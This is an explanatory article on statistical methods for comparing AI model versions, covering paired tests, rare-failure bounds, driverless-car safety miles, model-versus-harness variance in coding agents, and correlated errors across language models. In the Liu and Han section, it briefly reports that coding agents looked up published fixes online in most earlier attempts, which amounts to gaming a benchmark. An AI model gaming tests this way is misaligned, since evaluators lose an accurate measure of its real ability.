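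Running both models on the same tasks usually saves a lot of testing because models tend to agree on most tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, a calculation that ignored the pairing required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's paired test. Equivalence tests also need fewer tasks with pairing. If two models both fail 10% of tasks but disagree on only 4%, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 860 shared tasks, compared with 3,900 separate tasks for each model.

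Counting flips without considering their direction can mislead. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of running the same model with less precise numbers. One flipped 8.7% of the answers and left accuracy essentially unchanged, while the other flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a clearly significant drop. McNemar's test distinguishes these cases because it compares the number of flips in each direction.

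McNemar's test cannot show that two models behave alike. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of them the two still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. McNemar's test correctly gives no evidence of a change in accuracy in that case, even though about a third of the outcomes changed.

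A company that has already switched models in live use cannot directly compare them on the same conversations, because each customer dealt with only one of them. It can feed recorded messages to both models, but this works less well for long conversations, because a different first answer would have led the customer to write a different reply.

### Rare failures

When failures are rare, a long period without any may be weak evidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen. If the retailer's new model makes no wrong offers in 300 chats, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3/300, or 1%. The old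 model's 2% is outside that range, but 1% is still plausible.

The problem is much greater for road deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet's rate is no higher than that would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

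Estimating the death rate of driverless cars to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, showing this with 80% power would take more than 11 billion miles. Even that figure assumes researchers know the human rate exactly, but that rate is an estimate and changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

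One objection is that these calculations ignore everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that earlier evidence. Its author and his colleagues have extended this approach to cases where the car or its use changes. He still finds that strong claims are hard to prove, and that the confidence gained from safe driving depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand.

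Comparing two versions of a car's software is harder than comparing one version with a known rate, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose an update halves the crash rate, and each version drives the same number of miles in similar conditions. About two-thirds of all the crashes should then involve the old version, compared with half if the update made no difference. To tell these apart with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the total number of crashes must be about

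[(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68.

That is about 45 crashes with the old version and 23 with the new one. Kalra and Paddock use a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. If the old version crashes at that rate, each version would have to drive about 24 million miles. To compare deaths instead, with the old version again at the human rate, each would have to drive about 4.2 billion miles.

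When failures are few, it is easy to miss a real improvement. Suppose a fleet would average four crashes a year with the old software and two with the new. There is still a 27% chance that it will have at least as many crashes in a year with the new software as in a year with the old. A fall from ten crashes to five would not be strong evidence that the update worked either, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time if the underlying crash rate had not changed.

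### Exposure and the mix of cases

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of opportunities to fail. Miles are a convenient measure of exposure for cars, but a poor one for failures that can happen only in particular situations. A car can illegally pass a stopped school bus only if it meets one, so its exposure to that failure falls to almost nothing in the summer holidays, however far it drives. A better measure would be the number of stopped school buses it meets.

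A change in how people count failures can also hide a change in the true rate. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. If an update halves the true crash rate while better monitoring raises the reported share from 40% to 80%, the reported rate stays the same. Companies may well monitor more closely after replacing a model that caused trouble, so the two changes can easily happen together.

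A change in the mix of cases can hide an improvement on the road, just as the gift chats did for the retailer, even with accurate counts and equal mileage. In this invented example, a carmaker updates its driver-assistance software, and drivers start using it more in cities:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 8 crashes in 8 million miles | 2 crashes in 4 million miles |
| City | 12 crashes in 2 million miles | 18 crashes in 6 million miles |
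| Total | 20 crashes in 10 million miles | 20 crashes in 10 million miles |

The highway rate fell from 1 crash per million miles to 0.5 and the city rate from 6 to 3, but the overall rate stayed at 2 because the share of miles driven in cities rose from 20% to 60%.

One remedy is to apply the new rates to the old mix of roads. With 8 million highway miles and 2 million city miles, the new software would have had 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 3 = 10 crashes instead of 20. This adjusted figure shows whether the update made the software better on the roads where people already used it. The unadjusted total still matters to the carmaker, especially if the update itself encouraged people to use the system in cities.

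The result also depends on choosing a fair comparison group. The human death rate that Kalra and Paddock use includes motorcycles, which have about 20 times as many deaths per mile as the overall average. Leaving motorcycles out lowers the human rate, so driverless cars have to be safer to match it.

Adjusting for the mix divides the crashes into smaller groups, which makes the rate for each group less certain. Two highway crashes in 4 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 1.8 per million miles, a range that includes the old rate of 1. The carmaker would need many more highway miles to be confident that the update had made highway driving safer.

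## Controlled swaps of models and harnesses in language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents can avoid many of these problems by giving every version of an agent the same tasks under the same conditions. They can also swap the harness as easily as the model. Several research groups tried both swaps in 2026, and they disagree about which one changes the results more.

### Crossing models with harnesses

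In a crossed design, every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. Suppose the furniture retailer tests two models in two harnesses on the same 100 refund chats, and runs each pairing twice. The table gives the number of failures in each run:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18, 22 | 28, 32 | 25 |
| Model B | 38, 42 | 8, 12 | 25 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 25 |

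In harness X, model A averages 20 failures and model B averages 40, while in harness Y, model A averages 30 and model B averages 10. Switching models therefore changes the average by 20 failures in either harness, but in opposite directions. Both models average 25 failures across the two harnesses, so an engineer who looked only at the overall averages might wrongly conclude that the choice of model makes no difference.

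Researchers usually describe such results by dividing up their variance, the average squared distance from the overall mean. They write the result y of each run as

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α is how far the model's average lies from μ, and β is the corresponding difference for the harness. The interaction, γ, is how far a pairing's average lies from μ + α + β. Rerun noise, ε, is how far a single run lies from its pairing's average.

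In the example, α is 0 for both models and β is +5 for harness X. Model A in harness X should therefore fail 25 + 0 + 5 = 30 times, but it fails 20 times on average, so γ is −10. Squaring each term and averaging over all eight runs gives 0 for the model, 25 for the harness, 100 for the interaction and 4 for rerun noise. These add up to 129, so the shares are 0%, 19%, 78% and 3%. If the retailer had run each pairing only once, it could not have separated the interaction from the noise.

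The shares also depend on which models and harnesses the researcher picks. Adding a very weak model would raise the share attributed to the model, even though the other agents stayed the same.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and rerun noise for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On work with clinical data files, where the agents rarely succeeded, rerun noise accounted for 40% and the model for 36%, so a single run of each model would not have reliably shown which was better.

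### When the better model depends on the harness

The invented example has a real counterpart in *When Agents Fail*. Zhang and colleagues crossed four models with four harnesses on four benchmarks, and three of the models with the same harnesses on two more. Every agent attempted every task four times. With some extra systems and conditions, the study covers 111 settings and 52,168 recorded runs. On 45 software repair tasks, two of the models solved these percentages:

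| | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

Replacing DeepSeek with MiniMax would lower a team's success rate by 5.5 points in Codex CLI but raise it by 30.6 points in OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, the 5.5-point fall could easily be chance, so MiniMax may not be the worse model in Codex CLI. But chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two results.

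The published averages for all sixteen pairings can be divided in the same way as the retailer's. They give these shares, each of which includes a little rerun noise:

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (service requests over several turns) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 (software repair) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
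| LOCA-Bench (planning over long contexts) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

Every row covers the same models and harnesses, so the model's share ranges from 9% to 86% only because the kind of task differs. On LOCA-Bench, a company using the DeepAgents harness could have tried all four models without solving more than 24% of the tasks. Switching to Codex CLI would have raised every model's score, with MiniMax's rising from 24% to 87%. Changing the harness would have helped much less with a persistent failure on VitaBench.

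### Harness swaps compared with reruns

Liu and Han tested whether changing a coding agent's harness alters its results more than rerunning the same agent does. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The minimal one, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, for running commands, and doesn't shorten the conversation when it grows too long. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted 447 others. Liu and Han blocked the agents' internet access because agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of earlier attempts.

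On the hard tasks, the median harness swap flipped 13% of the outcomes, the same as the median rerun, while the median model swap flipped 26%. Some of that gap reflects differences in the models' ability, since the weakest solved about a quarter of the hard tasks and the strongest about four-fifths. But the agents' edits fit the same pattern. Swapping the harness changed which files they edited about as much as a rerun did, and swapping the model changed this more.

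On the larger set of tasks, four models and three harnesses gave 12 comparisons between two harnesses on the same model. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero, so the harnesses would count as equivalent in a test with that margin. Liu and Han settled on 5 points after running these tasks, but this was stricter than their original margin of 10, so the late choice is less of a concern than it would normally be. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

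With Qwen3.8-27B, however, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer of these tasks than the other two harnesses. The likely reason is a limit on the length of the model's replies. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could explain the gain. If the limit is the cause, a company could prevent these failures by switching either to a harness that asks the model to continue or to a model that writes shorter replies.

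OpenCode also did well with a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the hard tasks, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, but on the larger set the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

The reruns also prevented a false finding. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

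### The claim that harnesses matter more

The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that, on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much between harnesses as between models, a claim it calls the Binding Constraint Thesis.

They reason that a model depends on its harness for its context and for any memory of earlier steps. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines how soon it reports a tool failure to the model, whether the relevant facts are still in the context by then, and whether anything checks the final result. On this view, no improvement in the model can make up for a harness that lacks such feedback.

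One objection is that a capable model can supply some of the feedback itself, for example by running a program's tests before it finishes. Liu and Han's results support this objection, at least for software repair. On the larger set of tasks, the bare mini-SWE-agent came within 5 points of Claude Code with each of the four models.

The position paper's own experiment used GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which had similar scores on a coding leaderboard. Each model ran twice in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness had no retries, checks or context compression, while the fullest had all three and could also return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5. Changing the model within one harness never changed the score by more than 5 points. On average, the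 variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

Rerun noise could account for the differences between the models. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 for the average of two runs. If these agents varied as much, two equally good models would differ by up to 6.6 points 95% of the time. The gaps between models are all no larger than that, while the gains from the fuller harness are larger.

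Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found that changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons, which they take as evidence of interaction. Six is the most that three models and three harnesses allow. But if the models were equally good and chance alone set their order in each harness, six reversals would still occur about 47% of the time.

The thesis also has two versions, and one can hold when the other doesn't. In the first, the harness's share plus the interaction exceeds the model's share. In the second, the average variance between harnesses exceeds the average variance between models. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction adds the same amount to both averages, so the second version depends only on whether the harness's share is larger than the model's. On the 45 software repair tasks in *When Agents Fail*, the first version holds by 66% to 34%, while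 the second is a tie. Counting the interaction on the harness's side is hard to justify, because it belongs equally to the model.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The position paper picked three models that were close together and built three harnesses to be far apart, which makes a high ratio likely. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did nearly the reverse, with eight models ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran on 54 benchmarks, both in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in its own maker's harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the paper estimated that the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. Each maker's harness ran only that maker's models, so the study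 can't show how well one company's harness suits another company's model.

Wang and colleagues give the clearest demonstration. On the questions about patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models when they used all five models. When they used only three of the five, with the same tasks and harnesses, the ratio was 1.45.

The position paper limits its thesis to models of similar ability, so results from very different models do not refute it. It says a crossed experiment on long tasks would refute the thesis if switching between comparable models changed the results more than switching harnesses. None of these studies quite provides that result. For a company with a persistent failure, the thesis supports trying another harness before another model of about the same quality, but it offers little guidance on moving to a much better model.

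*DeltaScience* (2026) tested 11 pairings of model and harness on 65 research problems, five times each. The model HY4 scored 38.3 out of 100 in a harness called DSH and 27.3 in one called CodeBuddy, a difference of 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4). Replacing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with HY4 in DSH raised the score by 6.0 points, and replacing the smaller HY4 Flash with HY4 in CodeBuddy raised it by 5.1. The harness swap changed the score more than either model swap, but it was the only harness swap in the study. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61.3 in a third harness, Codex. Because HY4 never ran in Codex, it is unknown how much of its 23-point deficit to Astra a better harness would remove.

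Step limits may matter too. The position paper stopped each attempt after 50 steps, while Liu and Han allowed 300. One of Liu and Han's models averaged between 88 and 141 steps per hard task, depending on the harness. Under a 50-step limit, a harness that wastes steps would fail tasks that it could solve with a higher limit.

Some apparent differences between harnesses come from how well the researchers connected them to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. This may also explain part of the result in *DeltaScience*, where CodeBuddy scored zero with both of its models on the 11 tasks that required specialised chemistry tools, apparently because it could not operate them. Those tasks account for about 2 points of DSH's 11-point lead.

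A harness can also present tools in a way that a particular model handles badly. Wang and colleagues built a version of their test harness in which the model had to find each tool with a search function and then request it through a special command. In 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations, Qwen3.6 kept calling the tools directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. The score did not change, but the agent used three times as much text.

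A bad connection causes failures for a company that runs the agent as it stands, just as a bad design does. But a researcher comparing harness designs has to repair the connection first.

Without reruns, it is also harder to tell whether a difference in scores is noise, though noise can't explain the largest gaps. The position paper cites a leaderboard on which the model o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in a general-purpose harness than in one built for coding, which is far more than scores vary between reruns. That variation is a serious problem for claims about gains of 2 to 5 points, which are common in announcements of new models and harnesses.

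### The same rate and the same kind of failure

Two agents with the same failure rate may need different repairs, because one may run out of time while the other answers wrongly. In Wang and colleagues' study, the harnesses often differed in whether the agent produced an answer. On clinical calculations and patient histories, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. But on the questions that the agents answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

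The opposite can also happen, where the rate changes but the kind of failure does not. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined seven models in three harnesses on 89 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a diagnosis of each of the 1,184 failed runs, and two people checked every draft against the full record. They looked for the decisive error, the one that led to the failure, and sorted these errors into three categories:

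- Epistemic errors, where the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.
- Competence errors, where it lacked the knowledge or skill.
- Environment errors, where something outside the agent blocked it.

In one epistemic error, an agent received a message that `sudo` was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and built everything in the wrong place.

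Success rates ranged from 19% to 45% across the 21 pairings of model and harness. Epistemic errors were the largest category in every pairing, at 44% to 80% of failures. This does not establish a common cause that persists across models and harnesses, because the category covers five types of error, from acting on a false assumption to forgetting a stated requirement. Two models can both have mostly epistemic failures while making different mistakes on different tasks.

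An error type's share of failures can also stay stable while the number of those errors changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19% of tasks in the MiniSWE harness and 40% in Terminus-2. Epistemic errors made up 57% of its failures in MiniSWE and 58% in Terminus-2, but they fell from about 46% to 35% of all attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same change of harness reduced total failures from 65% to 60% of attempts, while epistemic failures rose from about 42% to 48%. With at most 89 attempts per pairing of model and harness, the shift for Claude could be chance, but it shows why a company should count each kind of failure separately.

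Zhao and colleagues' choice of runs may also have favoured the epistemic category. They left out 1,197 runs that stopped abnormally or never finished, mainly because of the harness or the computing infrastructure. A company using the agent would still have to deal with those failures. Like other studies based on reading records, this one did not correct the supposed error and rerun the agent to see whether it would succeed.

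Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample. In 6,028 failed runs of three leading models, wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests were the most common problems whichever harness the model used. A language model assigned most of the problem labels, and it agreed only moderately with human judges.

### Failures in teams of agents

The best-known study of kinds of failure, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), covers systems in which several agents share a task. Expert annotators read 150 records of such systems at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. The resulting list, called MAST, has three groups: flaws in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and missing or faulty checks on the result. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

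A language model then applied the list to many more records. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses the same list, reports that the model's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a score of 0.77 on the chance-corrected scale. The full collection published with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* contains more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair some of the systems without replacing the model. In ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, they changed the hierarchy of roles and how the agents checked their work. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, reports that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough by themselves. This shows only that these particular changes were not enough, just as an unchanged failure rate after a model swap shows only that the particular swap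 was not enough.

Cemri and colleagues nevertheless concluded that better models alone would not fix every failure on their list, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion as a finding and uses it to justify adding redundant agents instead of improving each one, but the conclusion is better read as a prediction. To test it, someone would have to run the same systems on the same tasks with a much stronger model, then classify the remaining failures without knowing which model produced them.

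The collection includes several models, but that does not mean each one was run with the same systems and tasks. A blog post, *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, lists GPT-4-series models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all far behind the models of late 2026. *MASIF* (2026), which reuses 1,048 of the records, lists GPT-4o as the model both for Magentic-One on general assistant tasks and for ChatDev on exam questions. If those two systems fail in different ways, the cause could be the system or the tasks, and the comparison gives no information about the model because both systems use the same one.

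The structure of a system also limits which failures it can have. In *Ask Your Advisor*, an agent could get help on a coding task from a stronger model. The agent often ignored the advice when something else decided when to ask for it. An agent with no adviser cannot fail in that way, so adding an adviser can remove some failures and create others while the total stays about the same.

The list of categories also affects which differences a comparison can detect. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with its own list of 65 types, drawn from earlier research and problems developers reported on GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no equivalent in MAST. A researcher who used only MAST to compare two models could miss differences in those failures and might conclude that both models fail in the same way.

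## Why models from different makers can fail on the same cases

If the furniture retailer's old and new models both miscount days across the end of a month, the rate of wrong refund offers stays at 2% even though the models cause them. We can't assume that a model from a different company will be free of the flaw. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s and found it false.

### Programs written separately

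N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable. Several teams each write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the programs at once and uses the majority's answer. The method would work very well if the programs failed independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California. Each student worked alone from the same specification to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results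 with those of a 28th program, which had already handled several million.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all the programs was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results with a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, because the specification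 was clear on both points. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

Advocates of N-version programming objected, chiefly Algirdas Avižienis, who co-wrote the fault taxonomy described earlier, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment used a small classroom problem, tested the programs too little and imposed no proper development method. They also cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

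In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that students had written the programs in all of these experiments, and that the programs in their own experiment failed less often than those in the critics' earlier studies. The critics had counted identical faults without testing whether their programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are quite different. The best answer to the complaint about method was a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the critics' own. Those programs did not fail independently either.

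Separate development still improved reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that systems using a majority vote among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. This gain was large, but much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

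In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically that programs can tend to fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. They considered all the programs that people might write for a task. Let t(x) be the probability that one picked at random fails on input x, which is higher for harder inputs. Averaging t(x) over the inputs that occur in use gives E[t], the average failure rate.

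For any one input x, two separately written programs fail independently, so the probability that both fail is t(x)². The average of this over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The second step follows from the definition of variance, Var(t) = E[t²] − (E[t])². If programs failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of (E[t])². Variance is never negative, so on average programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

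Suppose that for 1% of inputs, half of all programs fail, and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high.

If someone replaces one program with another in the same example, any input the old program failed on must belong to the hard 1%, so the new program has a 50% chance of failing on it too. On average, half of the old failures come back, and the expected failure rate stays at 0.5%, even though nothing outside the programs is wrong.

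As Littlewood and his co-authors point out, t depends on how people develop the programs as well as on the input. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore considered two programs built by different methods, A and B, each with its own t:

P(both fail) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A's programs can fail only on a certain 1% of inputs, and method B's only on a different 1%. Then a program from A and a program from B never fail on the same input, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in another experiment, which they call rather contrived.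 So using a different method can help a great deal, but it may not.

The method used to build a language model includes the training data, training procedure, architecture and targets. Different makers may share much of this, so the only way to know how much their models' failures overlap is to measure it.

### How alike language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, counting only the questions that both get wrong. This stops accurate models from looking alike merely because they both give many right answers. The data came from two public leaderboards:

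| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also highly correlated.

The paper then estimated how much each shared feature adds. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often than two average ones.

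The "random" column assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and the wrong options are Sydney, Vienna and Lima, most models that get it wrong will choose Sydney. The paper states that its measure does not account for this or for differences in difficulty between questions. The measure also leaves out how often two models get the same question wrong, which determines how many failures remain when one model replaces the other.

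Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that counts all the questions and corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so simple agreement makes them look similar. CAPA compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

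CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 0 if the models agree only as often as independent ones would, and higher if they agree more.

Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 four-option questions right, and five of their ten failures are on the same questions. Both are then right on 85 questions. Independent models would agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.813, where 1/3 is the chance that they pick the same wrong option. If the two models give the same wrong answer on all five shared failures, observed agreement is 0.90 and CAPA is 0.46. If they give different wrong answers on all five, observed agreement falls to 0.85 and CAPA to 0.20. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a model that favours one answer over another by 51% to 49% counts as close to a model with the reverse split.

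Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Swapping one leading model for another may therefore be a weaker test than swapping one mediocre model for another. A preliminary analysis also suggested that using Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer architecture, may not be enough to make the errors more diverse.

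Studies from 2026 give a clearer idea of how much changing supplier helps. Most of them measure the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when two models always err together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used leading models to judge which of two answers was better. The correlation was 0.42 between judges from different suppliers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

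*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate 529 quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with a baseline of 0.91 for two runs of the same model. Changing the model therefore made the errors less alike, but they were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families.

Switching to a model from a different family may remove few shared errors, even when it lowers the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to read from 15 models' internal activity whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell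 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The number of errors two models share also depends on each model's own error rate, so pairing less similar models does not help much if one of them makes more mistakes.

### Telling a shared flaw from a hard case

Models can acquire the same flaw in at least three ways. Their developers may have started from the same base model, trained on the same data, or used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Models without these links could still fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. The difference matters to the retailer because a more capable model may solve a hard case but may still repeat an error if it was trained on the same misleading data.

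The evidence that models share a common base is sometimes strong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This is unsurprising, since Meta based one of them on a text model related to the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, whose makers had announced no connection between them, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, which happened on about a fifth of all the questions. An undisclosed link is a more likely explanation than hard questions, because models on that leaderboard normally agreed only 60% of the time when both were wrong.

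Distillation is harder to detect. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid it, but a developer can also train on the outputs of another company's models. Their results show that similarity extends beyond a single developer's models, but they don't rule out distillation between companies.

Models from different suppliers had memorised similar passages, which is evidence that their training data overlaps but not that the overlap causes shared mistakes. The direction of the mistakes can be a further clue. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 items. The paper sorted these errors by whether the models had credited a script with a feature it lacked or missed one it had. If nearly all the errors about a feature go the same way,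 the models probably share a misconception, whereas guesses on an obscure question would tend to go both ways.

Several results suggest that difficulty only partly explains why models fail on the same cases. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In the study of estimates, models tended to err in the same direction on the same items, even after allowing for the size of the quantity. Mislabelled test items can also cause correct answers to be counted as shared errors, but removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the errors the models shared by only about 5%.

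*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Surprising events mislead people too, so the gap suggests that the models share something that people do not. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research on different questions.

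A more careful approach checks whether two models agree more than other models do on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had each model answer every question five times. For each pair, it counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, and compared this with how often the remaining models' wrong answers matched on that question. If most models that miss the capital of Australia say Sydney, two more that say Sydney are probably not closely related, but two that both say Lima may well be. This method can reveal a link between two particular models but not a flaw that every model has, because a mistake they all learned from the same web pages would look like an ordinary tempting answer.

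It is also unclear why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They may have more training data in common. Knight and Leveson suggested another possibility for the programs they studied: testing catches the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. In the same way, developers who test on the same public benchmarks may remove the errors peculiar to each model and leave those on cases that are hard for every model. Better models would then make more similar mistakes even if their developers shared no training data.

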